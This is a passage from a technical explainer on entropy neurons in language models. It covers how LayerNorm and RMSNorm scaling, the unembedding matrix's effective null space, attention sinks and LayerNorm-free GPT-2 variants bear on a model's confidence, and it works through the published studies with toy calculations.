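LayerNorm adds its bias after the division, so the offset $\mathbf{c}$ stays the same size while the rest of each logit shrinks. Suppose two tokens have input-dependent logits of 2.0 and 1.8, and the offset adds 0.1 to the second. The first token leads by 2.0 to 1.9. If the scale grows by a factor of 2.5, the logits become 0.80 and 0.82, and the second token takes the lead. The order flips once the scale more than doubles, because the initial gap of 0.2 between the input-dependent logits then shrinks below the constant 0.1.

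The offset also weakens the proof that entropy must rise. When $\mathbf{c}$ isn't zero, the derivative becomes

$$\frac{dH}{db} = -\text{Cov}_p(s,\,bs+c)$$

and a covariance can have either sign. If the input favours one token by 2 but the offset favours another by 3, the second token leads by 1. Doubling the scale increases its lead to 2, and the entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.37 nats. This is another possible reason for the cases that puzzled Gurnee and colleagues. As the residual stream grew longer and longer, the prediction would approach whatever distribution the offset alone produces, which needn't be uniform. How much this matters depends on the size of the offset in real models, and neither they nor Stolfo and colleagues report it.

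The other assumption fails because the unembedding matrix maps these neurons' output vectors to something small but not to zero. Call the small remainder $\boldsymbol{\delta}=W_U\mathbf{w}$. The logits are then

$$\mathbf{z} = b\left(\mathbf{s}+\frac{a\,\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}\right)+\mathbf{c}$$

The factor $b$ multiplies the remainder and the original logits alike, so a longer stream doesn't stop the remainder from reordering tokens. Leaving the offset aside, two tokens swap places if the remainder adds more to the lower one's logit than to the higher one's, and the difference exceeds the original gap. Neuron B in the earlier LogitVar example added 0.44 to one token's logit and 0.36 to another's, so it would reverse them if the second had been ahead by less than 0.08. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, many unlikely tokens must be closer together than this, and an entropy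 neuron probably reshuffles them all the time. This makes little difference to the prediction because their combined probability is very small.

The top of the ranking matters more, and Stolfo and colleagues examined it in Llama 2 7B. They mean-ablated last-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens and recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the top-ranked token changed. One group of neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the top-ranked token. These were also the neurons whose effect depended on the normalisation step. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that such neurons affect the model's confidence without affecting the token it predicts. This seems right for the usual case, but it is too strong as a rule.

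Tighidet and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of exceptions. They gave models prompts that contradict what the models learned in training, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of Italy followed by "Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether each model answered from the prompt (Italy), from its training (France) or with something else. The models always chose the most probable token, so changing the temperature couldn't have altered any answer.

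Mean-ablating the entropy neurons together changed some answers. The share of prompts on which the answer moved from one of the three categories to another was 0.1 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, 0.3 per cent in GPT-2, 0.5 per cent in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 1.0 per cent in Phi-1.5. The true share of changed answers may be higher, because swapping one "something else" for another doesn't count. These shares are small, and for most purposes the ranking holds. But in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons changed more answers than about 98 or 99 per cent of randomly chosen groups of the same size. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B the figure was a little over 90 per cent, so entropy neurons are evidently not the last-layer neurons least likely to change an answer.

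Extreme activations can change most of a model's predictions. Tighidet and colleagues also set each neuron to three standard deviations above its mean, or to its highest observed value if that was lower. This changed the category of 7.8 per cent of GPT-2's answers and 99.5 per cent of Llama-3-8B's. The algebra suggests a reason. As $a$ grows, the part of the logits that depends on the context shrinks towards zero. The rest approaches a constant, because it grows at the same rate as the scale that divides it. The model would then make much the same prediction whatever the prompt. This may not be a full explanation, because another of their results doesn't fit it easily. Setting GPT-2's neurons to their most common activation changed 93.8 per cent of the answers, but setting them to their median changed only 0.2 per cent. This difference, which they don't explain, is a reason to be careful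 with any result that depends on the replacement value.

### What changes with RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, so the derivation still holds with mean squares and mean products in place of variances and covariances. The scale is still the length of the vector divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and the points above about the length and angle of a push still apply. Stolfo and colleagues say that the lack of centring and bias in Llama 2 doesn't affect their experimental procedure.

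Because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, a neuron has one more way to lengthen the residual vector. Adding 1 to every entry of (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (2, 0, 2, 0). LayerNorm would subtract the new mean and still divide by 1, but RMSNorm would divide by the root mean square, which rises from 1 to 1.41. If the unembedding matrix of an RMSNorm model cancels a uniform shift like this, a neuron could flatten the prediction by adding the same number to every entry.

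Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm, which has no bias, so there is no offset $\mathbf{c}$. Without that offset, neurons with no direct effect on the logits would act as a pure temperature and could never change the model's first choice. Ablating the entropy neurons in these two models still changed about one answer in 200, so the changes must come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 the offset could also be responsible, and which of the two caused the changes can't be determined from the results of Tighidet and colleagues.

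## The effective null space of the unembedding matrix

An entropy neuron has a small direct effect on the logits. The size of this effect depends on which residual stream directions the neuron writes to and how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to each.

### Exact and effective null spaces

The null space of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ is the set of vectors $\mathbf{n}$ that the matrix maps to zero, so that $W_U\mathbf{n}=0$. The neuron in the earlier four-entry toy model wrote in the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), which is in the null space because it is at right angles to all three rows of that model's matrix.

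A trained matrix rarely maps any direction to exactly zero, so a graded version of the idea is more useful. The singular value decomposition supplies one. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_U = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\,\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The right singular vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors in the residual stream, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small. Each $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a unit vector that describes a pattern of changes to the logits. A unit step along $\mathbf{v}_i$ changes the logits by $\lambda_i\mathbf{u}_i$, so the singular value $\lambda_i$ measures how much the matrix scales that direction.

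A vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream of two numbers are enough to do this by hand:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -0.9 & -1.1 \\ -1.1 & -0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U^{\top}W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 6.02 & 5.98 \\ 5.98 & 6.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix holds the dot products between the columns of the first. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives 12 times (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 0.04 times (1, −1). The two singular directions are therefore (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the singular values are the square roots of 12 and 0.04, which are 3.46 and 0.2. A step of length 1 along (1, 1) changes the three logits by 2.83, −1.41 and −1.41. The same step along (1, −1) changes them by 0, 0.14 and −0.14, which is about 17 times smaller overall. If the last two rows were both (−1, −1), the second singular value would be exactly zero.

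The effective null space consists of all linear combinations of the $k$ right singular vectors with the smallest singular values. In the example, with $k=1$, it is the line along (1, −1).

The decomposition also explains why a search for low LogitVar finds neurons that write to these directions. For an output vector $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\|W_U\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w})^2$$

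If the unembedding matrix is centred, the variance of a neuron's effect on the logits is the sum of its squared effects divided by the vocabulary size. A long output vector can have a low variance only if nearly all of its length is along directions with small singular values. LogitVar also divides each token's effect by the length of that token's row, so it matches this variance closely but not exactly.

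### Directions that shift every logit equally

A direction that raises every logit by the same amount also leaves the prediction unchanged. It is in the null space of the centred matrix but not of the raw matrix, which may amplify it greatly, since adding 1 to each of 50,257 logits is a change of length 224.

Centring can enlarge the null space by only one dimension. If two different directions each shifted all the logits equally, some combination of the two would leave the logits unchanged, so it would already have been in the null space. LayerNorm's centring can account for one more dimension, but the two together cannot explain a null space of a dozen dimensions.

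### Why GPT-2's null space is surprising

The unembedding matrix in GPT-2 Small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257, so it need not send any direction to zero, as a matrix that maps to fewer dimensions must. A direction is in its null space only if it is orthogonal to the rows for all 50,257 tokens.

Chance wouldn't produce singular values this close to zero either. Before training, the matrix's entries are roughly independent random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts that the smallest singular value of such a matrix, given its shape, is about 78 per cent of the largest. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) notes more generally that all the singular values of a non-square matrix start out above zero. The values close to zero must therefore have arisen during training.

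Stolfo and colleagues sorted the 768 singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix from largest to smallest and found that they drop sharply to near zero around index 755. They then calculated the cosine between the output vector of each of their six entropy neurons and every right singular vector. All six neurons write almost exclusively to the directions with near-zero singular values.

These directions suit a neuron that works by lengthening the residual stream. In the three-token example, an output of length 5 along (1, −1) changes no logit by more than 0.71 before the LayerNorm division. An output of the same length along (1, 1) strongly favours the first token, raising its logit by 14.1 and lowering the other two by 7.1. The added length would be useless without a normalisation step. In a version of GPT-2 Medium that Baroni and colleagues had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm,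 ablating the three strongest entropy neurons changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

### The null-space fraction

Stolfo and colleagues measure how much of a neuron's output lies in the effective null space with the null-space fraction:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ right singular vectors that span the effective null space. The numerator is the length of the output vector after projection onto that space, so $\rho$ runs from 0 to 1.

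A high $\rho$ can be misleading because $\rho$ is a share of the vector's length, and only the squares of these shares add up to 1. Suppose a neuron in the three-token model has the output vector (3, −1), with a length of 3.16. Its component along (1, −1) has a length of 2.83, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.89. Its component along (1, 1) has a length of 1.41, which is 45 per cent of the vector's length. The neuron raises the first token's logit by 4 for each unit of activation and lowers the others by 1.6 and 2.4, so it does not behave like an entropy neuron. Even with $\rho$ at 0.99, the component outside the null space would be 14 per cent of the vector's length.

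Even a random direction has some overlap with the null space. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, so a share of $k/d$ falls within any $k$ of them, and $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For 12 dimensions out of 768, this is 0.125. Individual directions vary, and the highest $\rho$ among 3,072 random directions, one for each neuron in the layer, would be about 0.22. A neuron with $\rho$ far above 0.22 is very unlikely to have that much overlap by chance.

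### Where the null space ends

Researchers choose the size of the effective null space. Tighidet and colleagues used a different cutoff from Stolfo and colleagues, even for the same model.

| Study | Model | Null-space dimensions | Share of all dimensions | $\rho$ expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 12 of 768 | 1.6% | 0.125 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 40 of 768 | 5.2% | 0.228 |
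| Stolfo and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 40 of 4,096 | 1.0% | 0.099 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | 96 of 4,096 | 2.34% | 0.153 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5 | 48 of 2,048 | 2.34% | 0.153 |

Stolfo and colleagues also use 1 per cent for GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. Adding dimensions to the effective null space can only raise a neuron's $\rho$, and it also raises the chance level, so values from studies that set different boundaries aren't directly comparable.

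Tighidet and colleagues say they start the null space at a sharp drop in the singular values. Yet their boundary falls at exactly the same fraction, 3/128, in four models from four developers, which would be an odd coincidence if each boundary followed that model's own drop. In GPT-2 Small, their null space has 40 dimensions, about 28 of which come before the drop that Stolfo and colleagues describe.

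In some models, the effective null space may have no clear boundary. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The singular values decline smoothly into the smallest 5 per cent, which Xu treats as a group, and the mean square of that group is still 31 to 41 per cent of the mean square over all directions. Only the two Qwen3 models have singular values near zero, two in one model and three in the other. These arise because Xu folds the gains of the final RMSNorm into the unembedding, and some of those gains are close to zero.

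The term "null space" therefore describes GPT-2 Small well, but it is an exaggeration for most of Xu's models. In those models, the directions with the smallest singular values affect the logits less than other directions do, but their effect is far from zero.

### Small changes to the logits can still change the prediction

Xu also tested whether directions with small singular values have little effect on the prediction. Xu ran each of the ten models on 1,024 passages of 128 tokens. At the last token, Xu replaced the part of the residual stream in the bottom 5 per cent of directions with its average over a separate set of passages, and held the normalisation scale fixed. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length within randomly chosen sets of directions.

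Changes in the bottom directions moved the logits less than random changes did, as expected from their small singular values, but they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. In the two Qwen3 models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 3.5 and 4.1 times as large as for the random changes. Across the ten models, the top-ranked token changed in 25 to 48 per cent of passages, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for the random changes.

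The three-token matrix shows how this can happen. Its second and third tokens differ only along (1, −1), the direction with the small singular value. If these two tokens are tied and the first is very unlikely, a step of length 1 along (1, −1) splits their probability 57 to 43. A step of the same length along (1, 1) moves the logits 17 times as far but leaves the two tokens tied. A singular value reflects every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas the prediction depends mostly on the gaps between a few plausible tokens. Xu found that the two most probable tokens in a passage differ along the bottom directions much more than two tokens picked at random.

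This is a serious objection to treating a high $\rho$ as proof that a neuron's direct effect is negligible. Neither $\rho$ nor LogitVar accounts for which tokens are plausible in a given context. A neuron could have a high $\rho$ and a low LogitVar and still change the relative probabilities of two leading candidates, which fits the earlier finding that ablating entropy neurons changed some of Llama-3-8B's answers.

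Xu's result doesn't refute the account of entropy neurons. Xu replaced everything in the bottom 5 per cent of directions, including contributions from every layer, while an entropy neuron adds a single fixed vector. Xu also didn't test GPT-2, whose smallest singular values are much closer to zero. Most of the extra loss came from a minority of passages, and in the median passage the loss rose about as much as it did under the random changes. Determining whether a particular neuron has a negligible direct effect requires ablating it.

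### How the null space might arise

Stolfo and colleagues propose dropout as one cause of the effective null space. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside a model to zero at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. The researchers reason that this encourages the model to store the same information in several places. Such redundancy would make some columns of the unembedding matrix nearly predictable from others, which would give the matrix singular values near zero.

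Two versions of Pythia 160M differ only in whether the developers applied dropout to the residual stream, so comparing them tests dropout's effect on the null space. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values in its unembedding matrix, and the difference was largest for about the last ten. This is good evidence that dropout can deepen a null space.

This comparison covers only one pair of small models. It examines the unembedding matrix, not the neurons, so the suggestion that dropout makes entropy neurons more common remains a guess. Stolfo and colleagues add that models trained without dropout may also have entropy neurons.

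The choice of Pythia 160M may also matter. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tracked the singular values of Pythia's unembedding matrices through training. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the values became increasingly uniform and then degenerated abruptly, at about the time the models' performance fell. If dropout affects the timing of this collapse, two versions compared at the same point in training could differ partly because one has collapsed further.

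Weight decay could also explain the effective null space. During training, each token's gradient update to the unembedding matrix along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is proportional to the component of the normalised residual stream along $\mathbf{v}$. If no layer wrote to that direction, the update would be zero and weight decay would shrink the matrix along it. Entropy neurons do write to it, so the tokens that activate them produce updates. But these updates could cancel on average if the neurons' activations were unrelated to the model's errors on particular tokens, and weight decay could then still keep the matrix's component along $\mathbf{v}$ close to zero.

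The closest experimental evidence concerns individual tokens rather than directions. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) describes four small models whose vocabularies included 500 tokens that never appeared in the training data. With weight decay and separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the input embeddings of all 500 tokens shrank at exactly the rate that decay predicts, to about 41 per cent of their initial length after 3,000 steps. They didn't shrink when the experimenters switched off decay for the embeddings or made the two matrices share their weights. The experiment confirms that decay shrinks weights that receive no other updates, but it doesn't show that this is how a null space forms.

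Using the same matrix for the token embedding and the unembedding is called weight tying. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) recommends it partly because it greatly reduces the number of parameters, and GPT-2 uses it. Apart from the effects of the LayerNorm gain and centring, GPT-2's token embeddings therefore barely differ along directions that have little effect on its output through the unembedding, which leaves those directions largely free for later layers to use. Tying isn't essential for entropy neurons, because Llama 2 has them despite keeping separate matrices. None of these studies compares the smallest singular values of the unembedding in otherwise identical models trained with and without tying, or with different amounts of weight decay.

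Xu suggests a different origin for small singular values. In simplified linear models, training keeps enlarging the weights that rule out implausible tokens, while the weights that set the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. The directions with the smallest singular values would then distinguish between plausible tokens. Xu's measurements support this, but they don't establish that the directions with the largest singular values rule out implausible tokens. The theory also fits directions with small but useful singular values, as in Xu's models, better than it fits the directions in GPT-2 Small that have almost no effect on the logits.

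Small singular values can be useful to a model. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that in some MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values harmed the model more than removing a tenth from the middle. The study didn't examine the unembedding, but its result is a reason not to assume that training has neglected a matrix's smallest singular values.

### Attention sinks use the same directions

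Other components besides entropy neurons also write to these directions. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the bottom 5 per cent of the unembedding's right singular vectors in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda calls this subspace "dark" because the logit lens is likely to miss its contents. The experiments suggested that the models use it for attention sinks, rather than for storing long-range information without disturbing the next prediction, as first hypothesized.

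An attention head's weights on earlier positions must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first token, a beginning-of-text marker called an attention sink, from which the head copies almost nothing.

In Llama 2 13B, the MLP block in layer 3 creates the sink by adding a very long vector, almost entirely in the dark subspace, to the first token's residual stream. Later attention heads can detect this vector because their own matrices don't suppress the directions that the unembedding suppresses. The vector remains until the last few layers erase it and write the prediction for the first word of the text.

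Cancedda tested how much these signals matter on 405 prompts by removing parts of the residual stream after a given layer. The loss stayed high until the last 5 per cent of directions was put back, which suggests that the dark subspace holds more than noise. When Cancedda kept those directions and removed the 25 per cent just above them after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

To separate the sink from other possible uses, Cancedda ran another experiment that swapped the filtered components between texts at the same position instead of deleting them. The first token has nothing before it, so its residual stream is identical in every text and the swap leaves it intact. The other positions receive components from the wrong text. This time, restoring the last 5 per cent brought no sudden improvement, but the improvement reappeared when Cancedda filtered only the first token. Cancedda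 concludes that the main function of the dark subspace is to support attention sinks.

This conclusion is compatible with a role in regulating confidence. The sink vector sits mainly on the first token and disappears before the final normalisation, while entropy neurons write at every position in the last layer. Cancedda measured the average loss and didn't look for changes in entropy. The experiments do show that these directions are "null" only with respect to the unembedding, since the rest of the model can depend on them heavily.

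Both uses may appear in Gemma 2 2B. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) analysed the model's last layer with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Only 0.4 per cent of the dictionary's entries had more than a fifth of their weight in the last ten singular directions. Three-quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is unusually often.

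Removing some of these directions from the residual stream changed the entropy of the prediction much more than removing random ones. For the strongest pair, the effect shrank considerably when Sun and colleagues held the RMSNorm scale fixed, as expected if the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence. Removing others had almost no effect on entropy, and they speculate that these directions may carry the attention-sink signal. A component's alignment with the null space is therefore not enough to show that it regulates confidence.

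## Testing whether the effect passes through LayerNorm

To show that a neuron regulates confidence through the LayerNorm scale, researchers have to block that route and check whether the neuron's effect disappears. Stolfo and colleagues blocked it for one neuron at a time in an otherwise unmodified model, while Baroni and colleagues blocked it permanently by fine-tuning GPT-2 models until they could run without LayerNorm.

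### Ablating a neuron with the scale free and frozen

Stolfo and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. Here the cause is the neuron's activation, the outcome is the loss, and the intermediate variable is the LayerNorm scale.

They run the model on a text and record the final residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ and the loss at each token. They then mean-ablate neuron $i$, which changes the residual stream to $\mathbf{x}^{-i}$, and calculate the loss again in two ways. In the first calculation, LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the new vector, as it normally would. The average size of the change in loss is the neuron's total effect:

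$$\text{TE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{W_U\mathbf{x}^{-i}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x}^{-i})}+\mathbf{c}\right)-\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{W_U\mathbf{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}+\mathbf{c}\right)\right|\,\right]$$

In the second calculation, LayerNorm divides the new vector by the old standard deviation, which gives the direct effect:

$$\text{DE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{W_U\mathbf{x}^{-i}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}+\mathbf{c}\right)-\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{W_U\mathbf{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}+\mathbf{c}\right)\right|\,\right]$$

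Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The formulas differ only in the denominator of the first term.

The toy neuron from the earlier derivation wrote in a direction that the unembedding ignored completely. At an activation of 1.73, it doubled the scale and reduced the logits from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0. If its average activation is zero, ablating it while the scale is free to change returns the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14 when the first token is the correct next token. With the scale frozen at 2, ablating the neuron changes neither the logits nor the loss. The neuron's direct effect is therefore zero, and its entire effect passes through the scale.

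### Six entropy neurons and 100 random ones

Stolfo and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens from C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. They compared the six entropy neurons they had selected with 100 randomly chosen neurons.

For the random neurons, the total effect didn't differ significantly from the direct effect, measured with the scale frozen. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

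The direct effects are small partly because Stolfo and colleagues chose neurons with low LogitVar. With the scale frozen, ablating a neuron changes the logits by $(\bar{n}_i-n_i)\,W_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}/\sigma(\mathbf{x})$, and when LogitVar is low, $W_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ is small relative to the norm of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$. A small direct effect was therefore likely, though Xu's results suggest that the neurons could still have had a large one by separating a few leading candidates.

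The total effect is more informative because the selection didn't guarantee it. If the neurons only added a constant bias, as Katz and Belinkov suspected, their activations would always equal their averages, and mean ablation would change nothing. So the activations must vary on ordinary web text, and this variation must affect the loss.

Most of the random neurons have output vectors of ordinary length, a weakness they share with the controls that Gurnee and colleagues used. The experiment shows that entropy neurons depend on the scale much more than a typical neuron does, but it does not show how they compare with other neurons that have equally long output vectors.

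### What the ratio measures

To compare all the neurons in the last layer, Stolfo and colleagues calculated

$$1-\frac{\text{DE}(i)}{\text{TE}(i)}$$

and called it the fraction of a neuron's effect that the final LayerNorm mediates. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest null-space fractions also had the highest values of this ratio. They repeated the comparison in models from other families, with broadly consistent results.

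They considered changing only the LayerNorm scale and measuring the resulting effect, instead of using the ratio. They decided against it because a neuron with a long output vector that strongly promotes one token could also score highly on that measure. The ratio is high only if the direct effect is small compared with the total.

However, the ratio isn't strictly a share of the total effect. Both effects are averages of absolute changes in loss, so a path that raises the loss and a path that lowers it can cancel in the total effect even if each is large when measured separately.

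An invented example with a two-token vocabulary shows how extreme this can be. In the first text, the first token leads by 2 logits and is the correct next token. In the second text, the same is true of the second token. In both texts, ablating a neuron lowers the first token's logit by 0.4 through the direct path and reduces the LayerNorm scale, which multiplies all the logits by 1.2. The table shows the resulting changes in loss.

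| | First text | Second text | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | +0.057 | −0.040 | 0.049 |
| Scale only | −0.040 | −0.040 | 0.040 |
| Both together | +0.010 | −0.072 | 0.041 |

In the first text, the direct path shrinks the correct token's lead and the scale path widens it again, so the two effects nearly cancel. In the second text, both paths widen the lead. The average direct effect (0.049) is larger than the average total effect (0.041), and the ratio is −0.18. Taken literally, this would mean LayerNorm mediates a negative share of the neuron's effect, even though the scale path alone changes the loss by nearly as much as the whole ablation.

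High values of the ratio are much easier to interpret. Let $S$ be the average size of the further change in loss when the scale is released after the neuron has already been ablated. The total change at each token is the direct change plus this further change, so by the triangle inequality $\text{TE}\le\text{DE}+S$, and therefore

$$\frac{S}{\text{TE}}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

If the ratio is 0.8, then releasing the scale changes the loss by at least 80 per cent as much as the whole ablation does. A low or negative ratio gives no such minimum. In the example, $S$ is 0.040, more than 95 per cent of the total effect. The ratio can therefore identify neurons that act through the scale, but it may miss some that act through both paths.

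The ratio also doesn't measure how important a neuron is. A neuron with a very short output vector that lies entirely in the null space would have a ratio of 1 and almost no effect, so finding the neurons that matter requires the total effect as well. The correlation between the ratio and the null-space fraction is less surprising than it might seem, because writing to the null space reduces the direct effect whatever the size of the total effect.

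### Why direct logit attribution misses these neurons

Direct logit attribution holds the LayerNorm scale fixed, so a neuron that writes to the unembedding null space gets an attribution close to zero for every token. Ranking the neurons in GPT-2 Small by their attributions would place the entropy neurons near the bottom. Stolfo and colleagues point out that an analysis relying on this method would have missed the mechanism.

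The same error can occur with other components, such as attention heads. Suppose a token has a logit of 10, and direct logit attribution assigns 1 of that to an attention head. Removing the head would lower the logit to 9 if the LayerNorm scale stayed fixed. If the scale also falls by 5 per cent, dividing by the smaller scale gives 9.47, so the logit drops by only 0.53, about half the attributed amount. The small change in scale has this large an effect because it applies to the whole remaining logit, which is nine times the head's contribution.

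Errors of this kind cause the 49 per cent discrepancy that Baroni and colleagues found for the attention heads in GPT-2 Small, measured on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 66 per cent). The discrepancy was 58 per cent in a copy of the model with ordinary fine-tuning. It was exactly zero in a copy without LayerNorm, because the logits in that copy are a sum of separate contributions. Baroni and colleagues use "direct effect" for the change in the logits when they remove a component and let the scale respond, which is closer to what Stolfo and colleagues call the total effect.

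Baroni and colleagues based the 49 per cent figure on the logit of a single token, so it doesn't measure the error in the predicted probabilities. A change that moved every logit by the same amount would count as an error without affecting those probabilities.

They also found that removing LayerNorm didn't improve every approximate method. Attribution patching quickly estimates the effect of replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Its estimates for GPT-2 Small were no more accurate without LayerNorm, so most of its error must come from other nonlinear steps in the model.

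### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The models without LayerNorm build on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024). Heimersheim removed the normalisation from GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens, which raised its loss by about 0.05. A commenter on the forum version, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, expected the entropy neurons to disappear and asked whether the model would still regulate its confidence.

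Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. They replace the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant $\bar\sigma$, the average standard deviation over the tokens in a training batch:

$$\text{FakeLN}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\mathbf{x}-m(\mathbf{x})}{\bar\sigma}\odot\boldsymbol{\gamma}+\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

Apart from the added bias, this is a linear map, so a longer residual stream gives a longer output.

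Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they are replaced one at a time, with a few training steps after each replacement to let the loss recover. The LayerNorms that feed the MLP blocks go first, then those that feed the attention blocks, and then the final one. In GPT-2 Medium, the 73 replacements took place between steps 20 and 188 of a 500-step run that used about 260 million tokens.

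The training loss also included a term that penalised differences in the final LayerNorm scale between token positions, to keep the training stable. Entropy neurons work by creating these differences, so the training discouraged the model from using them even before the final LayerNorm was removed.

As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model for the same number of steps, without the penalty and with every LayerNorm intact. The table gives each version's average loss on the Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources, excluding passages with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

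| GPT-2 model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Compared with the control, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and by less than 0.02 in the two larger ones. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit. Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the later version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they make the more cautious claim that these models can perform comparably without it.

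On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model, though the median barely changed. Three of the 10,000 passages caused the increase. They contained tabs and other characters missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. A final LayerNorm makes losses this large impossible in practice because its output vector always has the same length, which limits how large a logit can get.

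### The neurons without their mechanism

To find entropy neurons, Baroni and colleagues ranked the last-layer neurons in each version by weight norm divided by LogitVar. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) ranked highest in all three versions. They still had long output vectors and wrote mostly to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

Mean-ablating each neuron in turn on 1,000 passages raised the original model's loss, most for neuron 3144. The same ablations had a smaller effect in the control and no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

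Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered the average entropy by over 3 per cent, or roughly 0.09 nats, and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent, so the neurons' variation makes that model less confident on average. The same ablation changed neither entropy nor loss in the model without LayerNorm.

The algebra nearly guarantees this result, so it is not decisive evidence that the neurons need LayerNorm. Once the scale is a constant, a neuron can affect the prediction only through $W_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, which is close to zero for a neuron that writes to the null space. The result could have been different only if fine-tuning had turned the neurons' output vectors towards directions that the unembedding uses, which it did not do, at least within 500 steps. The experiment therefore confirms that these neurons have no important route to the output other than the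 LayerNorm scale, as Stolfo and colleagues had already found by freezing the scale in the original model.

The survival of the long output vectors also doesn't suggest that the neurons were still useful. With the learning rate and weight decay that Baroni and colleagues used, an unused weight would shrink by less than 0.2 per cent over the 312 steps after the last replacement. The argument that weight decay removes useless weights applies to a full training run but not to so short a period.

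The neurons also weakened in the control model, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm still in place. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their training settings were responsible. They also observe that the effective null space shrank slightly after fine-tuning, so the neurons' output vectors overlapped more with directions whose singular values are small but not negligible. They don't claim to have established this as the cause. The drop from the original model to the one without LayerNorm therefore overstates the effect of removing LayerNorm.

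GPT-2 XL didn't follow the pattern of the smaller models. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three entropy neurons made it more confident "rather than" less. This must be a slip, because the ablation also made GPT-2 Medium more confident, so they probably mean that GPT-2 XL's entropy rose. That could in principle happen if the neurons' output partly cancels the existing residual stream and so lowers the LayerNorm scale, but they don't test this explanation.

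### Overconfidence without LayerNorm

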